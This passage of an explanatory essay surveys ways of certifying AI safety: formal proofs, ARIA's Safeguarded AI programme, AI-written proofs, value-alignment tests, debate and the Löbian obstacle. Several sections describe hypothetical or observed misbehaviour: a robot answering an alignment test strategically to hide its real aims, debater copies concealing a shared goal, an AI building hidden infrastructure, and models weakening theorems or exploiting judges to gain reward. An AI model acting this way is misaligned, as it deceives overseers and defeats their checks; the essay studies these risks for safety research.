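The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. If the patient's kidneys are failing, the drug level might be as likely to rise as to fall. The chance of reaching level 10 would then be 20 per cent, even though the certificate would still be correct for the original model. Ammann's plan therefore includes monitors that compare the model with what is happening and can hand control to a simpler backup system. A monitor might detect that the level was rising too often, though perhaps not before the level became dangerous.

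### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that nobody could build adequate world models for the AI threats that people fear most. He was criticizing, among others, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark, who had argued in 2023 that people can control advanced AI only by requiring proofs of safety.

Dickson objects that a proof is about symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. To prove that a new DNA sequence will not harm anyone, a verifier would need a model of what it does inside a human body. Another objection is that even a perfect model of the body can't predict anything about a particular patient without measurements of the patient's present state, and no instrument can measure a whole body in the necessary detail.

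Omohundro answered that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together give physicists a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life. Engineers also have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits, and some researchers are translating such models into Lean. Critics replied that knowing the basic equations is different from being able to work out their consequences. Engineers use different approximations for an optical fibre and a steel beam, and they fit both to measurements. Someone who knew only quantum field theory could not work out in practice how water freezes under pressure. This criticism looks decisive for biology, since a cell is far more complicated than ice.

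Omohundro and Tegmark's better reply, similar to CSER's about Rice's theorem, is that engineers can design systems to be provably safe. This also reduces the need for data. If a drug pump's valve cannot open beyond a certain width, an engineer can prove a limit on the flow by measuring the valve, without knowing anything about the patient's kidneys. That limit may still be too high for some patients.

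When asked whether he meant to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro said he was focusing on infrastructure. He wants software without security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attack and hardware that leaks no signals. He also wants people to accept a design from an untrusted AI only when the design comes with a proof that a trusted program can check.

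Protecting a system from attack is much easier than proving that it will not harm anything else. One critic gave the example of a program that sends ordinary requests to a database server and accidentally triggers an unknown bug there. To rule this out, a verifier would need a model of every server the program might contact. Another critic pointed out that an AI could avoid verified infrastructure altogether by building its own in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem.

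### ARIA's change of course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put guaranteed safe AI into practice since mid-2024, when its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began under Dalrymple. According to Ammann, the programme set out to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does. Early plans included uses in energy networks and clinical trials.

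In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for a non-profit that would have developed the machine-learning part of the system. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. Ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

ARIA then dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. Deploying AI safely offers less protection if anyone can get a similar model without the safeguards. Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

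The programme moved the £18 million into tools that help AI agents write models, specifications and proofs, and help people review them. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams work in eight-week stages, and a separate group tries to break what they build.

One of the funded projects, Keystone, is about the software that runs language models for customers. Many customers' queries may share one graphics processor, so a fault could expose one customer's data to another or interrupt service for everyone. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the project's aim as producing such software with strong, machine-checked guarantees of correctness. These guarantees would cover how the software handles queries, but not the quality of the model's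 answers.

For now, ARIA's programme has moved from guaranteeing what an AI system does in the world to strengthening the software that AI might attack. Omohundro had described much the same priority in his exchange with Dickson's supporters. ARIA says it still believes in the original vision, and Ammann still hopes to reach power grids and medical devices, but the programme ends in 2027.

### Proofs written by AI

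Verifying software used to take more work than most organisations could spare, even for small programs. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, contains about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof took about 20 person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). In a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real vehicles, including a helicopter that can carry a crew.

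AI has made proofs much easier to write. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude, the company's language model, wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, largely on its own. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported a similar advance for ordinary software. Anthropic's researchers and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

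The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of random or mutated inputs and watch for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the researchers automatically turned these tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not test them all. The proofs, written for the proof checker Rocq, total about 180 million lines. A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions took roughly 600,000 lines.

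Trying to prove that a program never crashes is also a good way to find bugs that crash it, because the proof fails at the step where something can go wrong. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, and prepared fixes for them.

Rocq checks every step, so people can trust the result without reading 180 million lines. The ARIA call that funds Keystone makes the same point: "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". People still have to read the specification. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 ways of calling the libraries, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. A library that misread every file without crashing could still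 pass. Claude also proved the stronger property that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

It is less clear how far this has changed ordinary practice. In May 2026, Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, still described formal verification as too expensive for most production software. By November, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thought that AI had made it mainstream, but found that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (August 2026), which describes how one formal methods expert built a verified stack with AI agents, goes further and argues that at AI speed, large-scale development is usable only with machine checking. Its evidence comes from that one expert, who does not claim that others would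 get the same results.

### Specifications that AI gets wrong

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the risk lies in the statements that people or AI systems choose to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which an AI tool had to translate deliberately wrong reasoning into Lean. The reasoning claimed that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51, when the correct answer is 5 × 9 = 45. The tool declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

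The tool could produce this result without deceiving anyone, but training can encourage such results. Dalrymple thinks that proof checkers give AI systems feedback that is much harder to exploit than ordinary tests, because a proof must cover every case. That is true when the theorem is fixed, but Tolmach and Klaus warn that a system that may also write the theorem can earn the same reward by weakening it.

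An AI-written model of a program can be wrong too. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a system that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but matched little of Etcd's code. Across frontier AI systems, such formal models scored nearly 100 per cent for correct syntax but only about 46 per cent for agreement with the real software. Running the formal model and the program on the same inputs can reveal some of these differences. A translator that follows fixed rules is safer, because its developers can prove the rules correct or repair a faulty one for every program at once.

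### Errors in software that people had verified

Human experts make similar mistakes. The company Cryspen publishes a verified library for ML-KEM, a standard method of agreeing on secret keys. One step of the method expands a short number y of d binary digits by calculating 3329 × y / 2^d and rounding to the nearest whole number. A program can round by adding half the divisor before it divides and discards the remainder, so here it should add 2^(d−1). In Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), the company's critics showed that the formal specification added 1664 instead, a figure that belongs to a different step. For d = 1 and y = 0, the two versions give

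- standard: (0 + 1) / 2, which rounds down to 0
- specification: (0 + 1664) / 2 = 832

The library's code followed the standard, so the error in the specification did not harm users. The error remained for about 18 months because the build system accepted, without checking, the proof linking the code to the specification. Completing that proof without correcting the specification would have required replacing the code's correct arithmetic with incorrect arithmetic.

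Symbolic Software was in a bitter dispute with Cryspen, but anyone can check this calculation. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, the statement Symbolic Software was answering, Bhargavan (2026) wrote that Cryspen explains to its users what it verifies and against which specifications, and that it had begun revising its documentation to make these limits clearer.

Verified software can also fail because of a component that the proof leaves out. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library, and proved in Lean that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. (This theorem cannot be the whole specification, because a program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it.) *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that a Claude agent ran 105 million tests on the library and found no memory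 errors in the verified code, but found one in the Lean runtime, the software that supplies memory to every Lean program.

The runtime reserves 24 + n bytes to store n bytes of data. A malicious 156-byte file can list its contents as 2^64 − 1 bytes long. The sum then overflows, as in Bentley's binary search, and wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes but lets the program write far more. The agent also crashed lean-zip through unverified code that reads archive headers.

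Anthropic's proofs avoid some of these problems because they apply to compiled code and therefore also cover any errors the compiler introduced. They still depend on the models of the processor and operating system.

### Proofs about the software around a model

These examples give a fair idea of what proofs now establish about working software. Verified kernels meet their specifications, verified compilers preserve the meaning of the programs they translate, and widely used libraries do not crash on inputs of limited size. The proofs about neural networks themselves cover robustness to small changes or limits on outputs, and none of these results concerns a model's goals.

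Verifying the infrastructure around AI can still limit the damage that a model with bad goals could do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends this because agents may act in ways that people cannot fully monitor and may try to exploit weaknesses in the infrastructure. Securing only the parts that people can define formally would still leave an agent fewer weaknesses to exploit. RAND, an American research institute, took up the subject in June 2026, and Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises RAND's question as whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on.

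Suppose a hospital lets a language model draft prescriptions, and a small program passes an order to the drug pump only if a pharmacist has signed it. Engineers could prove that no unsigned order ever reaches the pump, assuming that the hardware works as they have modelled it and nobody steals the pharmacist's signing key. They could do this without knowing anything about the model's parameters, and the proof would hold even if the model's goal were to poison patients. But the model also writes the summary that the pharmacist reads before signing. If the summary leaves out an allergy, the pharmacist may sign an order for a drug that the patient is allergic to, and the program will pass it to the pump without violating the property that was proved.

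## Can one AI system certify another?

A hospital could have a second AI system check the first one's prescriptions and the summaries the pharmacist reads. But the second system might also be mistaken or have bad goals, so it would need checking too. Gumbau Mezquita, whose undecidability results came up earlier, argues that adding supervisors this way can never produce a guarantee.

### The supervisor regress

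If a supervisor is weaker than the system it checks and observes only a fixed part of that system's behaviour, the system could change its response to an input outside that part without the supervisor noticing. Gumbau Mezquita argues that to rule this out, the supervisor must be able to represent anything the system might do. The supervisor is then as general as the system and as hard to certify. A third system could check the supervisor, but nothing would check the system at the top.

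The theorem behind this argument assumes that every supervisor keeps rewriting itself, in ways that can turn a safe program into an unsafe one. A developer can avoid that by keeping the supervisor's code fixed. If a system supplies a proof, the supervisor also doesn't have to anticipate everything the system might do, because checking a proof can be far easier than finding one. For example, Lean could check Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem even though Lean can't find such a proof on its own.

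A proof checker can be a program short enough for people to read themselves. They can also write a second checker independently and compare the results. The chain of systems certifying other systems then ends with a program that people have inspected, although they still rely on the hardware and software that run it.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that such a checker can be fast, but objects that a system would have to forgo safe actions whose proofs are too long or complex. After each change to its own code, it would also have to stop and wait for the checker, or else act without a certificate. These restrictions may be acceptable. The greater difficulty is that a proof requires a specification of good goals, and nobody has one. Without a proof, a supervisor has to rely on questions and arguments.

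### A driver's test for values

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) studied how few questions a tester needs to establish that a robot shares the tester's values. They call this short set of questions a "driver's test" because the tester could give the same one to any robot. A robot counts as aligned if every course of action that is best by its own reward function is also best by the tester's.

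Their main proof makes four assumptions:

- The robot always acts so as to maximise some reward function.
- That function is a weighted sum of features that the tester also knows.
- The tester knows their own weights.
- The robot's answers reflect its real weights.

Suppose a robot delivers medicines at night, and only two features matter: deliveries made and patients woken. The tester gives each delivery a weight of 5 and each woken patient a weight of −2. The robot's weights, d and p, are unknown. The tester asks two questions:

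1. Would you make a delivery that wakes two patients, or stay put? The tester would deliver, since 5 − 4 = 1. If the robot also prefers to deliver, d + 2p > 0.
2. Would you make a delivery that wakes four patients, or stay put? The tester would stay put, since 5 − 8 = −3. If the robot agrees, d + 4p < 0.

If we plot d against p, each answer confines the robot's weights to a half-plane, the area on one side of a line. The two half-planes overlap in a wedge, where p is negative and a delivery is worth between two and four times as much as a patient's sleep. If every delivery in this hospital wakes either at most two patients or at least four, any robot in the wedge will make the same choices as the tester, so the tester doesn't need to find out the exact weights. The inequalities are strict, so they also exclude a robot whose weights are both zero, which would have no reason to choose correctly.

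The certificate holds only for this hospital. A robot with weights of 7 for a delivery and −2 for each patient woken passes both questions. In a new ward, it would make a delivery that woke three patients, since 7 − 6 = 1, while the tester would not, since its weight for a delivery is 5 and 5 − 6 = −1.

For robots that plan many steps ahead, each inequality has the form

w · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

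where w is the list of the robot's weights, s is a situation, a is a best action by the tester's standards and b is a worse one. Φ gives the expected total of each feature after an action, with later amounts discounted, if the robot then follows a policy that is best for the tester. Many of these inequalities are redundant, and a linear program can remove them. In a small grid world with a goal, open ground and water, two questions were enough. In a simulated driving task, one test needed only six questions to classify every robot correctly when the researchers used a simulated person's preferences. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72 per cent.

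### A two-question test for many environments

Brown and colleagues also proved that a test of two queries can cover infinitely many environments, however many states they have. The environments must share the same states and the tester's reward function, but may differ in which actions are available and what those actions lead to.

The method is similar to using lotteries to measure how much a traveller values Bangkok. The tester builds two artificial environments. In each state, the robot can either stay for ever or accept a gamble between the states that the tester considers best and worst. Suppose the tester values a state at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 and allows an error of 0.05. In one environment the gamble has a 70 per cent chance of the best state, and the robot should stay. In the other the chance is 80 per cent, and the robot should gamble. If the robot chooses correctly in every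 state of both environments, its rewards must be within 0.05 of the tester's everywhere, once they are on the same scale. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot can then never lose more than 1 of a possible 10 units of total reward, by the tester's standards.

"Two queries" understates the work, because each query requires the robot's whole policy. With 1,000 states, the tester must examine 998 choices in each environment. The test is also incomplete, since a robot that narrowly fails may still be aligned to the required accuracy. The tester must also be able to assign a value to every state, which for a hospital would mean solving the specification problem first.

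### Irrational and strategic agents

A tester cannot extrapolate from a robot's answers to its other choices without assuming that the robot is rational. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can only sample a robot's actions cannot establish exact alignment from any finite number of samples. For example, a robot that makes a dangerous choice in one of every thousand trials on average has about a 90 per cent chance of making none in 100 trials. The assumption of rationality does not fit current language models well, because their choices are often inconsistent.

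A robot can also defeat the test by answering strategically. If it knows the tester's weights, it can answer as if they were its own, and the half-planes then confine only the weights it is pretending to have, no matter how many questions the tester asks. A perfectly rational robot may do this. If passing the test leads to years of work in a hospital, a robot that wants the job has a reason to answer correctly whatever it plans to do there. The theorem doesn't account for this incentive because it treats each test environment as the robot's whole world.

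### Interactive proofs

Computer scientists have studied how a weak verifier can check the claims of a powerful system that may be lying. In an interactive proof, the verifier asks questions that a liar could not keep answering correctly. Suppose a colour-blind person has two balls that look identical to them, and somebody claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks if they were swapped. If the balls are the same colour, the other person can only guess, and has less than a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

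Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a fast verifier can use interactive proofs to check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponentially long. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that the theorem requires a mathematically precise task. It fails if the answer depends on human judgements that the verifier can get only by asking people.

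Suppose a long contract is acceptable only if a lawyer would approve all 10,000 of its clauses. If an AI system lied about one clause, a verifier would have to ask the lawyer about nearly all of them to be confident of finding the lie. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that an interactive proof can still work if a small share of wrong judgements would not change the result. If changing the result would take errors in more than 1 per cent of the judgements, about 300 random checks would find one of those errors with 95 per cent probability. This works for rating the contract overall, but not when a single bad clause could make it unacceptable.

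### Debate

A verifier can do better if a second AI system has an incentive to point out the bad clause. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two systems, each trained to win, argue for different answers in front of a human judge.

Suppose one system, Alice, claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. The other system, Bob, asks for the number in each half. There are 95 up to 500 and 73 above, so Alice must give a false count for at least one half to reach 169. Bob picks a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check Alice's addition and whether that number is prime. For the numbers up to 2^100 (about 10^30), the debate would take 100 rounds.

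Irving and colleagues prove that if both sides of a debate play optimally, a fast judge can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE. Chen and colleagues note that, unlike Shamir's theorem, this result still holds when the judge has to consult human judgement. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge needs to inspect very little of the debate, because the number of bits required grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem.

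Debate also avoids part of Gumbau Mezquita's argument. The result applies to weak supervisors that always look in the same places, but in a debate the opponent directs the judge to the flaw. This works only if the opponent can find the flaw and has goals that lead it to point it out. Irving and colleagues accept that debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which researchers have to test for each kind of question.

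### Repairs to the debate theorem

To expose Alice, Bob had to know how many primes were in each range. No computer could count them one by one for very large numbers, so the original theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed that assumption in 2023. In their version, one debater writes out an argument step by step and the other points to a faulty step. The honest side needs only a feasible amount of computation, even against a liar with unlimited power, and the judge consults a person about a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. But a debater must be able to write out the entire argument, which may be far too long for a difficult question.

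Letting the debaters expand only the disputed parts saves work, but it allows what researchers call an obfuscated argument, in which a debater knows that some step is false but cannot find it. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, so he knows that at least one of her ten claims is false. But he cannot find out which, because nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers.

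*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets Bob answer with probabilities. If exactly one of ten claims is false and neither side can tell which, Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice must then choose a claim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She will probably choose a true claim, for which Bob is wrong by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again at the next level, his error is likely to be about 0.01. Since her reward depends on the size of his error, she gains almost nothing by obfuscating. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can answer this way using not much more computation than Alice.

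The price is that some honest arguments fail too. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

whenever each supporting claim has at most a chance ε of changing. An argument with ten essential steps has a ρ of 10, because if one random step fails, each step has only a 10 per cent chance of being that step, but the conclusion always falls. If two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of only 4. With three levels of debate, the average reward that the theorem guarantees to an honest Alice is 1/256 for a ρ of 4, but 1/10,000 for a ρ of 10. A training procedure would struggle to detect such a small reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and save debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

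Their theorem also concerns averages. It implies that well-trained debaters will usually answer correctly, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge will reach the right verdict in every debate. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because it used a faulty definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

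In experiments, debate has helped human judges more reliably than AI judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that reading a debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 per cent. Talking to a single AI adviser that argued for one answer did not improve their accuracy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology. Judges chose between a true statement and a false one before and after the debate. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the general topic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in some of the experiments, which involved 507 people in all.

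| Judge and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41 | 58 |
| People, single adviser | 51 | 49 |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 46 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85 | 79 |

After the debate, people judging alone were still wrong 42 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related question instead of the one debated, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. In panels of similar AI judges, a minority with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but its verdicts were much too unreliable to certify an AI system.

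How much a critic helps an AI judge seems to depend on how good the critic is. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming or logic problem, a critic comment on the answer, and a weaker model judge whether it was correct. Debate helped in three of five pairings, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Rounds after the first critique added no measurable benefit. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better, and judges often stopped checking for themselves once they had the critic's opinion. This explanation of when debate helps is tentative because it rests on only five pairings.

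A system may still become too strong for its judge to oversee. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared debate with three other contests between an overseer and a stronger system. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that models trained by debate exploited a weaker AI judge's mistakes less than models trained without an opponent. Carro and colleagues cite another experiment in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

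### Questions without a right answer

The researchers could measure these improvements because they already knew the answers. The theorems also assume that each question has a right answer that follows from small steps a judge can assess. A debate about whether an AI system's goals are good may end in a question such as whether honesty matters more than kindness to a frightened patient. If two reasonable judges disagree about that, optimal play leads to a different verdict with each judge, and neither verdict is an error that a better debate could correct.

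The question "Will this system ever deceive a patient?" has a right answer once someone defines deception, but the debaters may not know it. Irving and colleagues observe that two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. A hidden goal may be just as inaccessible. If both debaters are copies of the system being tested, they may also share a goal that neither wants to expose. The rules reward each copy for winning, but it may care more about keeping the goal hidden.

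### The Löbian obstacle

An AI system that doesn't intend to deceive anyone can also have trouble certifying another. Suppose a system acts only when it can prove, in a formal system F, that the action is safe, and it tries to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) why the first system may be unable to approve its successor.

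The system can prove that its successor will act only on proofs in F. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, it also needs the principle

if F proves "action b is safe", then action b is safe

for actions that it has not examined yet. This may look trivial, but F cannot prove such principles in general. For example, replace "action b is safe" with "0 = 1". Since 0 does not equal 1, the principle then amounts to the claim that F never proves 0 = 1, which means that F is consistent. Gödel proved that no consistent system of this kind that includes arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

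In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved more generally that F can prove "if F proves P, then P" only when it can already prove P. The system can therefore rely on its successor's proof that an action is safe only if it can already prove this itself in F. It cannot give the successor general permission to act on whatever the successor later proves, even though that was the reason for building the successor.

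An AI system can avoid this obstacle if its proof system is stronger than its successor's. If we add to F an axiom stating that whatever F proves is true, a system that uses the extended version can approve a successor that uses F, but that successor cannot approve another that uses F. Repeating this extension ten times allows ten handovers, each to a system that can prove less.

Allowing every generation to trust the next completely can cause a different failure, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose a system has to make sure that somebody eventually presses a button. It proves that its successor will ensure this, so it doesn't press the button itself. Every later system reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

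Another approach is to accept high probability instead of proof. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* learns to give a high probability to the claim that its proof system will not produce a contradiction in any proof up to a given length. It also learns, roughly, to trust its own future probabilities. But these results describe its long-run behaviour, so they do not guarantee that its trust is justified by any particular date.

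People can also supply the trust from outside. Mathematicians rely on Lean, although it cannot prove its own consistency, because they have other reasons to trust it. Similarly, a developer who trusts F could write a rule that lets the system hand over to any successor that acts only on proofs accepted by a fixed checker. The system would not have to prove that F is reliable, because the developer would have taken responsibility for that. The obstacle also does not arise when the successor's safety follows directly from its code, as with a program that can never open a valve beyond a fixed width.

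### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In practice, outside assessments of frontier models depend on people's judgement of the evidence. METR, for example, reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risks from its own models and agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was low.

Such a review is much weaker than a certificate, because outsiders cannot recheck METR's conclusion the way anyone can recheck a Lean proof. The conclusion depends on judgement, so they have to trust METR's competence and independence, as they would trust a company's auditor.

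Such a conclusion can also go out of date. If it depends mainly on what current models can't do, it gives little reassurance about a more capable model, even one with the same goals.
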